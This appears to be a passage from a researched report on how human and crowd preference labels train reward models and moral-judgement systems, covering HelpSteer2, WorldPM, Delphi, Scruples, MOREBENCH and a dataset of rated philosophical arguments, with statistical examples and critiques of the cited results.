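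NVIDIA still collected these labels with unusual care. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the answer, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others and dropped about a tenth of the samples because raters still disagreed on them. In all, NVIDIA excluded about half of the annotations from the final dataset.

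Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 in the first batches to 0.706 after these improvements and 0.791 after the final filtering. Clearer instructions probably account for some of this rise, but discarding disagreements raises agreement automatically. The dataset therefore under-represents answers on which careful people differ, which a developer would most need when people dispute what the model should be trained to do.

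The careful labeling seems to have helped. A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on RewardBench when trained on about 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, and 73.9 when trained on Anthropic's much larger 2022 dataset. The answers in HelpSteer2 also came from newer language models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a reward model trained on a pool of existing preference datasets did no better than one trained on their own curated mixture.

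### Does style explain the third pattern?

Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective tests reward style. If Arena users like long answers with many headings, a reward model that learns to ignore length will predict their choices less accurately, even if it has become a better judge of content.

To test this, they add a correction for style to the model's prediction. They measure four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each feature, they take the difference between the two answers and divide it by the sum, then put the results on a common scale. The corrected score difference is

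$$R = \alpha D + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3 + \beta_4 z_4$$

where *D* is the difference between the reward model's scores and each *z* is a difference in style. A fitting procedure chooses the weights α and β that best predict the labels in the test.

Suppose one answer has 300 tokens and the other 100, so the length feature is 200/400, or 0.5. This example leaves out the common scale and the other features. The reward model scores the longer answer 0.4 points lower, which gives a 40% probability that people prefer it. If α is 1 and the fitted weight for length is 1.2, the correction adds 0.6. The score difference becomes +0.2, and the probability rises to 55%. The correction accounts for the labellers' preference for longer answers, so the reward model isn't penalised for leaving that preference out of its scores.

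The correction changed the results substantially for Arena users and GPT-4, but hardly at all for HelpSteer2. The change also grew with more votes and larger models, as one would expect if WorldPM was becoming less influenced by style. After correction, the 72B model outperformed the 7B model on the Arena and HelpSteer2 labels but still did slightly worse on GPT-4's.

The procedure fits the four style weights to the same labels that the test uses, and it could always set them to zero, so correcting for style can't make the loss worse. A lower loss after the correction is therefore not evidence by itself. The difference between the datasets is more informative, because the procedure could adjust the same four weights on all three and found little to correct in HelpSteer2.

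That difference also creates a problem for the explanation, because the loss on HelpSteer2 did not fall with more votes either, even though style barely affected its labels. Wang, Dong and colleagues report that its helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. Its annotators were therefore judging something close to what the tests with known answers measure, and the 72B model kept improving on those tests. The annotators may have been unable to recognise errors that the larger model had learned to spot, or most of the errors in HelpSteer2's answers may have been easy enough for the model to recognise after relatively few votes. The published results don't show which of these explanations, if either, is correct.

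Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, even after the correction, they cannot explain why more training brings no improvement. The fitted α also rescales the model's scores, so growing overconfidence can't be the whole answer. They control only for length and formatting, and mention emotional and cultural preferences as factors they could not measure. The model's documentation, Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, suggests that a subjective judgement averages over many qualities, and that the model improves on some and gets worse on others. This is plausible, but the researchers provide detailed evidence only for style.

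The model first learned that voters like long answers, and learned the exceptions more slowly. On held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, its accuracy was already 82% early in training and then stayed roughly level. When the shorter answer had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly for the rest of the run. The model's predictions came to depend less on length, but they still correlated with it more strongly than the voters' choices did.

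In a best-of-N test, whether more training data still appeared to help WorldPM depended on the benchmark. For each prompt, WorldPM picked the best of 256 answers, and a language model judged its choice. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told to decide which answer is best "from a human perspective", the 72B model did best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to look for concise answers, it kept improving until about 10 million. The different instructions may not be the only cause, because the two benchmarks also use different questions.

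### Fine-tuning with and without the votes

Training on the forum votes could be good preparation for a second stage of training, even if the votes alone don't improve a model's predictions of subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on three datasets, starting either from WorldPM or from a model of the same size that had not been trained on the votes.

They describe all three as human preference datasets, which is misleading. The 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 have human labels, but Wang, Dong and colleagues report that GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback, which supplied 100,000 pairs. They also list a reward model by RLHFlow, the project behind the remaining 800,000 pairs, among those trained on GPT-4-generated data. Only the HelpSteer2 runs clearly used crowd votes followed by carefully made human labels.

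The table summarises 18 tests of the reward models' choices, with the correction for style applied. Changes are in percentage points, with each test weighted equally.

| Fine-tuning pairs | 7B: tests improved | 7B: average change | 72B: tests improved | 72B: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 15 | +2.6 | 17 | +3.3 |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 13 | +1.2 | 12 | +1.4 |
| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 17 | +1.3 | 11 | +0.3 |

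The forum stage helped most with the smallest dataset, as it had in Anthropic's experiment. With 800,000 pairs, the 72B model gained almost nothing on average and did worse on seven tests. For example, its accuracy fell from 87.81% to 86.20% on RM-Bench mathematics and from 85.66% to 84.50% on planted factual errors. The 7B model still benefited with that many pairs. Differences of a point or less on single tests could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

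The paper reports gains as relative percentages, which makes them look larger than they would in percentage points. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the 7B model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.02% without the forum stage and 96.44% with it. The paper reports this 8.4-point gain as 9.57%. The 72B table lists some gains above 10%, but none of these exceeds 8.6 points.

Some gains were larger without the correction for style. The 7B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 detected planted factual errors 51.9% of the time without the forum stage and 65.1% with it. After the correction, the rates were 78.3% and 82.2%. Much of the benefit apparently came from the forum stage reducing the model's reliance on length, which the correction does for both models. Reward models are ordinarily used without this correction, so the uncorrected scores are probably closer to what a developer would see.

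The second stage also weakened the model's ability to detect factual errors. WorldPM detected about 90% of the planted errors before fine-tuning, while the 72B versions fine-tuned on the three datasets detected between 79% and 85%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts this ability and moves the model towards whatever accuracy the new dataset supports. Mixing some forum pairs into the final stage might preserve more of the ability, but the researchers do not report trying this.

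More votes before fine-tuning brought diminishing returns. Most of the benefit had appeared by 5 million pairs, and only scores on tests with known answers improved steadily as the number rose to 15 million.

In a final experiment, the team used reward models to train a chat model with reinforcement learning. Starting the reward model from WorldPM raised the chat model's scores on all five of Alibaba's internal benchmarks, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for open questions to 7.9 for programming. The benchmarks follow Arena-Hard's method, so these are gains in how a language model rated the answers.

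### 7,000 careful labels against 800,000 others

The 72B results allow a rough test of whether forum votes plus a small, careful dataset can replace a large one. All scores include the correction for style.

| Test | 7,000 pairs, no votes | 7,000 pairs after votes | 800,000 pairs, no votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat-Hard (misleading answers) | 84.87 | 87.28 | 84.21 |
| OffsetBias (polished but wrong answers) | 83.14 | 89.76 | 87.89 |
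| RMB harmlessness | 69.42 | 70.34 | 60.47 |
| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 64.76 | 66.68 | 68.14 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 70.50 | 78.76 | 82.28 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 72.78 | 77.69 | 87.81 |

The model trained on forum votes and then the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs beat the one trained on 800,000 pairs on the first three tests and lost on the others. Over all 18 tests, it won seven and lost eleven. That is a good result for a dataset less than a hundredth of the size, but the votes don't explain every win. HelpSteer2 alone was already ahead on Chat-Hard, and by almost 9 points on harmlessness. The votes helped more clearly on OffsetBias, where they turned a deficit of nearly 5 points into a lead of about 2. They closed 70% of the gap in programming but only a third in mathematics.

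The comparison is only suggestive because the two datasets differ in more than size. They contain different questions and answers, and different people or models labelled them. HelpSteer2 excludes programming prompts, which may be why it did poorly on programming before the forum stage. The researchers also used different batch sizes. A fairer test would draw 7,000 pairs at random from the 800,000, fine-tune WorldPM on those, and compare the result with a model trained on the full set. Even then, the method would reduce the labelling needed rather than the computing, because the forum stage adds 15 million training pairs.

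### Later tests by other researchers

The most direct independent test of WorldPM is in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), and its results are less favourable. Starting the reward model from WorldPM helped early in training, but an ordinary Qwen model of the same size caught up and finished slightly ahead on RewardBench. This is consistent with the small average gain that Alibaba's 72B model showed with 800,000 pairs. However, RewardBench alone is a weak basis for rejecting the method, because Liu and colleagues found that higher scores on it often failed to carry over to other tests.

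*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compared its own method, POLAR, with the version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. The researchers trained four chat models against several reward models and tested them on 20 benchmarks. WorldPM produced the highest average score of the conventional reward models for all four chat models. It was also by far the largest, with 72 billion parameters compared with 27 billion for the next largest, so its lead may be due more to its size than to its training on forum votes.

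POLAR did better still with only 1.8 billion parameters. It also has a pretraining stage, but that stage uses no human preferences. The model learns to tell whether two answers to the same prompt came from the same language model. It then learns human preferences from a smaller set of rankings. Skipping the pretraining stage lowered one chat model's average score from 62.6 to 59.5. This shows that a middle stage of training can help without forum votes. The results don't show that POLAR's pretraining is better than forum votes, because POLAR also compares each new answer with a reference answer and WorldPM does not.

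A pilot study, *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, makes the same point with less data. It builds preference pairs from the beginnings and ends of web documents, with no votes or annotators. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, compared with about 30 billion tokens in WorldPM's forum pairs, steadily improved scores on two versions of RewardBench. Part of what WorldPM learned from mathematics votes may therefore have come from the mathematics itself or from practice at comparing texts. A direct test would be to train one model on the real votes and another on the same answers paired without using the votes.

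Wang and colleagues expect reward models to matter less where programs can check an answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. They still consider reward models indispensable for subjective questions, where they think better methods of collecting and modelling judgements are likely to help more than additional forum votes. Their results only partly support this. More votes alone did not reduce the loss on subjective preferences, but after fine-tuning, models first trained on votes predicted Arena users' choices 0.6 to 1.9 points more accurately than models that were not.

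## Moral judgements: a large crowd dataset without agreed experts

People disagree about moral questions at least as much as they disagree about chatbot answers, and it is harder to say whose judgement should settle them. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put online Delphi, a language model that judges everyday behaviour. It outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) recounts that social media users began posting its outputs almost immediately. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) later reported over four million queries from the public.

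Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million crowd judgements from five existing datasets. Talat, Blix and colleagues (*A Word on Machine Ethics*, 2021) point out that all five took at least some of their text from Reddit. Three relied mostly or entirely on one forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The example counts in the table come from the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which leaves out Scruples.

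| Source | What people judged | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday actions, through rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | A moral and an immoral action in the same short story | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Whether a social media post is offensive | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short, clear-cut everyday scenarios | 21,000 |
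| Scruples | Which of two actions is less ethical | Not counted |

The number of separate human judgements is much smaller than 1.7 million. A program also turned the rule about protecting people's feelings into the statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled it as false. Other programs turned statements into questions, added context from the original story, or changed the punctuation. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, so each rule produced about five training examples on average, all of which repeat any mistake made by the person who wrote it.

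### What the 92.8% measures

Delphi started from UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions. Delphi can comment freely on a situation, agree or disagree with a moral statement, or say which of two actions is worse. To test it, Jiang and colleagues asked three Mechanical Turk workers whether each of 1,000 written judgements was plausible, and took the majority answer. Delphi's accuracy was 92.8%. Elsewhere the paper describes the same figure as agreement with the dataset's own crowd labels, but under either description it measures agreement with crowd workers' opinions.

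GPT-3 scored 60.2% on the same test, or 82.8% with some examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Adding examples closed more than two thirds of the gap between GPT-3 and Delphi, so part of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 probably came from knowing the dataset's conventions. Many of the items are not moral controversies. Talat and colleagues mention "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", which Delphi called bad, though it is unwise rather than immoral. Jiang and colleagues include such items deliberately, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional rules.

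The model needed very little of the data to reach most of its accuracy. With 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,700, it reached 86.9% on a larger automatic test. Using all the examples raised accuracy to 93.2%, roughly halving the error rate.

### Fine-tuning on 100 examples

The journal version also reports the experiment closest to two-stage training. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi on 100 examples from each of the five ETHICS tasks, the same moral tests that Anthropic used after its forum stage. They also fine-tuned it on two hate speech datasets, using 100 examples from Latent Hatred and 100 from each difficulty level they used in Dynahate. For comparison, they fine-tuned UNICORN and its predecessor, Google's T5, on the same examples.

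UNICORN is a useful baseline because Delphi is UNICORN trained further on the Norm Bank. The difference between them after fine-tuning therefore shows what training on the crowd labels contributed, which many experiments in earlier sections could not show.

| Fine-tuning task | Delphi's lead over the baselines |
|---|---|
| Dynahate | 4.05% over the best baseline |
| Latent Hatred | 5.81% over the best baseline |
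| The two hate-speech tests, on data from outside the fine-tuning set | 8.51% and 1.31% over the best baseline |
| ETHICS, five tasks | 2.5% to 100.9%, relative to the baselines' accuracy |

The crowd stage helped in every case, but the top ETHICS figure, which means that a score about doubled, is less impressive than it looks. Three of the ETHICS tasks count a group of items as correct only if every item in it is right. If each group has four items, a rise from 56% to 67% on single items could double the group score. On hate speech, Delphi had already seen 28,000 labelled posts from Social Bias Frames, so some of its lead may have come from practice on nearly the same task.

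Ethicists did not supply the labels for the second stage. Mechanical Turk workers wrote and checked most of ETHICS, and the longer stories in its commonsense task came from Reddit. The workers needed less philosophy than the task names suggest. The utilitarianism task, for example, requires judging how pleasant a situation is, which anyone can do without training in philosophy. Mechanical Turk workers also sorted the posts in Latent Hatred into hateful and not hateful, while trained annotators wrote Dynahate's examples to fool a classifier. The experiment shows that one large set of crowd labels makes other, mostly non-specialist, labels easier to learn, but not whether the Norm Bank would help a model learn the judgements of moral philosophers.

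Jiang and colleagues also tried to fix Delphi's mistakes with more labels. They picked 78,131 queries that the public had typed into the demo, most of them about gender, race or other social identities, and had at least three crowd workers correct the model's answer to each. They then trained an improved version, Delphi+, on these corrections and the Norm Bank.

### Training on a divided crowd

Delphi gives one verdict per question, which hides how many people would disagree with it. Scruples, which Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi published in 2021, keeps this information. Its main part consists of 32,000 true stories from the Reddit forum with 625,000 judgements by the forum's users, or about 20 per story. Users could blame the author, the other person, both or neither. One of the researchers' main conclusions is that many of the situations naturally divide people. (Delphi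 used a smaller part of Scruples, in which paid workers compared two short descriptions of actions.)

ETHICS discards contested stories. It includes a Reddit story only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of the voters agreed. This makes the test clean, but a model can do well on it without being exposed to any question on which people are split.

Suppose a man skips his sister's wedding because he doesn't want to pay for the flight. Twelve users blame him and eight blame his sister for choosing an expensive place. A developer who keeps only the majority label records that the man was wrong, exactly as if all 20 users had blamed him. The alternative is to train on the distribution of votes. If *v*ₖ is the share of users who chose answer *k* and *p*ₖ is the model's probability for that answer, the loss is

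$$L = -\sum_k v_k \log p_k$$

The table shows both losses for the wedding story.

| Model's probability that the man is to blame | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

As with Cho and colleagues' vote counts, the loss with vote shares is lowest at a particular probability, here 60%. A model that gives 99% has a much higher loss because eight of the 20 votes went the other way. Training on each vote as a separate example has the same effect, since the average loss is the same. A developer who has the individual votes can therefore preserve their distribution without any special method.

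Scoring against the majority label also makes different models look equal. A model that gives the man a 55% chance of being to blame and a model that gives him a 99% chance both count as correct, although the first is much closer to what the forum's users think.

Twenty votes are still few. If the whole forum were evenly divided, a sample of 20 users would split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time. Lourie and colleagues therefore also tried a Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood, which separates disagreement among people from the model's own uncertainty. The model outputs a positive number for each answer. If it outputs 6 and 4, it predicts that about 60% of users will blame the man, but the true share could easily be 45% or 75%. If it outputs 60 and 40, the prediction is the same but the likely range narrows to roughly 55% to 65%. The numbers should be larger for a familiar kind of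 quarrel than for a story unlike any in the training data.

Vote shares are also less informative than they seem. The forum's users can read one another's comments, so their judgements are not independent. A 60–40 split may reflect a lasting moral disagreement, or a badly told story that people read in different ways. And if there is a correct answer about whether the man was wrong, we can't determine it from the split.

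### The objection to averaging

Talat and colleagues argue that no way of averaging moral judgements yields what is right. Their argument has roughly these steps.

1. A model trained on people's judgements can at best reproduce the judgements of those people.
2. A moral judgement says how someone ought to act. A system that produces one for any situation is therefore prescribing, whatever its developers intended.
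3. Pooling works for questions with a single answer that someone can check. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average guess at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight.
4. Moral questions have no answer that anyone can check in this way, so treating the average judgement as the correct one is a category error.
5. Majorities have accepted slavery and the persecution of gay people, and in parts of Europe a majority still holds hostile views of the Roma.
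6. Societies correct such views through debate and dissent. A trained model freezes the judgements of one moment, and nobody can argue with it.

The argument about the ox is better read as saying that moral questions may have correct answers, but that we have no way to measure them as scales measure the ox. If they had no correct answers, Talat and colleagues could hardly say, as they clearly want to, that the majority is wrong about the Roma. If they do have correct answers, pooling could in principle still work, as Condorcet's theorem says, provided people judged independently and were right more often than not. Slavery is a reminder that neither condition can be taken for granted. When most people share a prejudice, a larger sample only makes the model more certain of the error. The conclusion therefore holds whether or not there are moral truths. If there are none, the average can't be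 one, and if there are some, it may miss them by an amount no one can measure.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is a model of descriptive ethics, which means it predicts what people would say. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing the judgements in it, and they also write that the system is not ready to be an authority for anyone's decisions. This answers the charge of a category error, because averaging opinions is a valid way to find the average opinion, as polls do.

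But a descriptive model should then be judged as a poll, and Delphi is a poor one. Its labels came mainly from educated, white American crowd workers. It labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean. It also gives verdicts such as "It's wrong", where a poll would report that "about 60% of American crowd workers would blame him".

Some of the researchers' own tests also do more than describe the crowd's judgements. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted a model's disagreement with any statement as a bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of them, most often for poor and homeless people, and Delphi+ on 0.7%. This standard comes from a declaration of what people are owed, not from a survey of the crowd,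 though I think few readers would object to it.

### Who would count as the expert?

The obvious remedy for shared error about skin lesions was to ask a dermatologist. Moral philosophers are the nearest equivalent for moral judgements, but they disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, roughly 100 questions, and about 1,800 replied. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rest were undecided or rejected the choice.

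| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics? (more than one allowed) | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save five? | Yes 22%, no 56% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
| Is abortion in the first trimester permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
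| Is capital punishment permissible? | Yes 18%, no 75% |

Whether eating meat is wrong is disputed by any standard. On capital punishment, philosophers mostly agree with one another but not with the public. Gallup's polls at the time found that a little over half of Americans supported the death penalty for murder. The same pattern made expert labels worth buying in the skin example. Here, though, it could mean that philosophers have noticed something the public has missed or that they share a political outlook, and no test comparable to a biopsy can settle which.

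Peter Singer made a well-known case for moral expertise in 1972. He argued that philosophers are trained to spot bad arguments, know the moral concepts and theories, and have time to think about moral questions and gather the relevant facts. They should therefore reach sound conclusions more often than people without these advantages. If Singer is right, ethicists' labels should at least contain fewer slips.

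C. D. Broad took the opposite view twenty years earlier, writing that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Sarah McGrath's 2011 argument is more worrying for a developer. People can identify good weather forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the weather, but they have no independent check on moral judgements, so moral experts might exist without anyone being able to identify them. A developer who selects experts because their verdicts seem sensible is selecting people who agree with the developer.

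There is also evidence that philosophical training doesn't remove ordinary biases. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. This was true even of specialists in ethics. The finding weakens Singer's claim about verdicts on unusual cases, but philosophers may still be better at finding the considerations that matter.

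A developer could also define experts by how they judge rather than by their profession. Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's approach to a procedure that John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher looks for the principles behind many people's judgements. Rawls counted only the judgements of "competent" judges, who are reasonably intelligent, well informed, open to reasons and sympathetic to other people's interests, and only those judgements that they made calmly and with nothing to gain. A developer could screen crowd workers by some of these criteria. This would be cheaper than hiring philosophers and wouldn't favour any one school of philosophy, but competent judges may still disagree.

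### Fine-tuning on one school's verdicts

Suppose a developer hires a panel of utilitarians as its experts and fine-tunes a crowd-trained model on a few hundred of their verdicts. The model has learned from the crowd that lying is usually wrong. The panel approves of lies that do more good than harm, so fine-tuning teaches the model to give less weight to the lie and more to its consequences. If the model generalises this, its verdicts on promises and theft will also change, even if the panel labelled no such cases.

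The test score will then rise, provided utilitarians also labelled the test. Suppose a utilitarian panel and a Kantian panel agree on 80 of 100 test cases and give opposite verdicts on the other 20. The crowd-trained model matches both panels on the 80 and matches the Kantian panel on 15 of the 20.

| | Agreement with utilitarians | Agreement with Kantians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85% | 95% | 90% |
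| After fine-tuning on the utilitarians' verdicts | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The developer can report a gain or a loss of 15 points, depending on who labelled the test. Because there are only two possible verdicts, each disputed case that the model newly gets right by one standard becomes wrong by the other, so the average of the two scores can't change. The higher score shows that the model has learned utilitarianism. To call that an improvement in moral judgement, the developer would already have to know that the utilitarians are right about the 20 cases.

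Improvement on the 80 undisputed cases would be more persuasive, since philosophers who disagree about theory reach the same verdict on those cases. The philosophers could still all be wrong, as most educated people once were about slavery.

Jiang and colleagues tried adding a philosopher's views as rules instead of labels. Their Delphi-Hybrid system uses ten principles from Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill". It splits a situation into parts, rewords it in several ways, and collects verdicts on all of these from Delphi and from the rules. It then looks for the largest set of verdicts that don't contradict one another and takes the majority of that set. In this search, Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation have three times the weight of a rule. Delphi had got the query "mass genocide for greater good" wrong, but Delphi-Hybrid gave it a negative verdict.

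The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the public, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Crowd workers supplied the answers treated as correct in both tests, so if Gert's rules had corrected a prejudice that most workers shared, the correction would have counted as an error.

### Criteria for reasoning instead of verdicts

Experts who disagree about a verdict may still agree on what a person should consider before reaching it. *MOREBENCH* (2025) builds on this idea with a test of 1,000 moral dilemmas, some about advising a person and others about an AI system acting on its own. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet, and a second expert reviewed and edited them. The 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria. About two thirds of the experts had a doctorate, and the others had professional experience related to moral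 philosophy. More than four fifths came from the United States, Britain or Canada.

Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. A response satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it. If *w* is a criterion's weight, the score is in effect

$$s = \frac{\text{sum of } |w| \text{ over satisfied criteria}}{\text{sum of } |w| \text{ over all criteria}}$$

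The formula printed in the paper would reward a response for meeting a harmful criterion, which contradicts the paper's description, so this example follows the description. Suppose a dilemma has criteria with weights of +3, +2, +1 and −3, where the −3 is for giving harmful advice. A response that misses only the second criterion and avoids the harmful advice scores 7 out of 9, or 78%. If it also gives the harmful advice, it scores 4 out of 9, or 44%.

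The researchers scored the reasoning of 14 models from 2025, using half of the dilemmas. A language model judged whether each criterion was met.

| What the criteria cover | Share of all criteria | Criteria satisfied, average |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 39% | 52.7% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 24% | 47.9% |
| Helping the person or system decide | 16% | 50.1% |
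| Reasoning clearly | 13% | 53.6% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 8% | 81.1% |

The paper's text gives 41.5% for weighing considerations, but the 14 models' scores average 47.9%. The high figure for avoiding harm is the least informative, because a response can avoid bad advice by giving very little advice. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because the researchers could score the full reasoning of open models, while closed models such as Gemini and GPT-5 usually show only a summary, which has fewer chances to meet a criterion. Length probably also explains why smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same company, since this pattern partly reversed after a correction for length.

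The models' scores had almost no correlation with their popularity among Chatbot Arena users or their results in mathematics and programming. If that holds with more models, a reward model trained on such users' votes would be a poor measure of moral reasoning by these experts' standards.

To check whether the criteria favour one side, the researchers had experts write essays on 30 of the dilemmas. One group wrote good arguments for randomly chosen conclusions, and another wrote good arguments for the opposite conclusions. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. This is the most useful result for a disputed target, because a model could raise its score without taking a side. However, thirty dilemmas are too few to rule out a bias of several points, and the criteria could favour different sides in different dilemmas but still balance on average.

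Two experts agreed closely when they independently checked whether responses to 100 of the dilemmas met each criterion. Their kappa was 0.75, compared with roughly 0.37 for the physicians in HealthBench. Kappa here measures whether experts read the criteria the same way. It doesn't show that they would reach the same verdict on a dilemma, or that they would write the same criteria if they worked separately. A Kantian may not accept that the number of people who benefit from a lie is a reason to tell it, so some of the disagreement about verdicts could become disagreement about which criteria to include.

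For a smaller set of 150 dilemmas, the researchers told the models which of five moral theories to use, and experts wrote the criteria from within that theory. Models satisfied 65.9% of the criteria for Kantian deontology and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. The researchers suggest that the first two theories are more common in academic writing, or that training on human preferences favours them. Each theory had only 30 dilemmas and its own criteria, so some theories' criteria may have been easier to satisfy.

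The benchmark only tests models; it does not train them. A developer could reward a model trained on crowd judgements for meeting the experts' criteria, then ask ethicists from several schools to compare its reasoning before and after this training. If a Kantian and a utilitarian both preferred the later reasoning, even on dilemmas where they reject its conclusion, that would be better evidence of progress than closer agreement with either one's verdicts.

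## Rating philosophical arguments: a few hundred labels, mostly from one expert

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects expert ratings of arguments about questions such as whether people have free will. The paper uses "conceptual" for questions where nobody can check the answers and there is no accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by arguing. The ratings rely on philosophers being able to recognise a good argument even when they reject its conclusion.

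Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. Bob might reply that the theory gives the wrong verdict in some trolley cases, or that it breaks down when the amount of well-being is infinite. Neither reply settles whether Alice is right, but people on both sides can see that the infinity objection barely matters if she limited her claim to finite cases, and that the trolley objection is weak if she already addressed those cases. The researchers conclude that it is easier to judge an argument than a conclusion, and easier still when the rater can see the text the argument criticizes. They add that both sides of a philosophical debate often agree on which arguments are important, even though few big debates have ever ended.

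Each item in the dataset contains a position, a critique of it and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. The raters use the same seven scales for every critique, whereas MOREBENCH's experts wrote new criteria for each dilemma.

### Seven scales and an example

| Scale (0 to 1) | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would it hurt the position if the claims under attack were false? |
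| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader tell what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it has no bearing on the position? |
| Single issue | Does it keep to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how far the critique refutes the position. A critique that scores 0.5 on both should make a reader who had accepted the position about a quarter less confident in it. To set the overall rating, the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" doesn't count against dualism unless the critique also gives reasons.

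Raters can often score a critique's centrality and strength in two ways. If a critique proves that a voting system fails some unimportant test, one rater may call it central but weak, and another strong but peripheral. The product of the two scores should be about the same either way, so the researchers compare raters on the product rather than on each scale separately.

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Three experts rated these two critiques of the argument.

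| | "The first premise already contains an 'ought'" | "The second premise is really a claim about what people ought to do" |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The critique of the first premise fails because that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks she is mistaken can still accept it. The critique of the second premise succeeds because anyone who accepts that all her beliefs are true must also accept her moral beliefs. This difference is easy to miss, and Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9 overall.

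The dataset in the paper has 951 critiques of 442 positions, which the researchers took from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, Caspar Oesterheld 211, Alexander Kastner 130 and Linh Chi Nguyen 103, and two others rated a few dozen each. At least six in ten critiques therefore have only one person's rating. Rating a critique of a short text took about 5 to 15 minutes.

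### What discussion changed

Cooper and colleagues compare two raters by taking a weighted average of the differences between their scores, with half the weight on the overall rating. Identical ratings give 0. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper had both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208. Kastner's and Nguyen's ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were.

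The researchers then tested agreement more carefully on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing one another's scores. Afterward they discussed their differences, with instructions to change a rating only if they had a reason to, and never just because others disagreed. The table shows how far various ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings.

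| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Raters' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after she checked them alone | 0.077 |
| Raters' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

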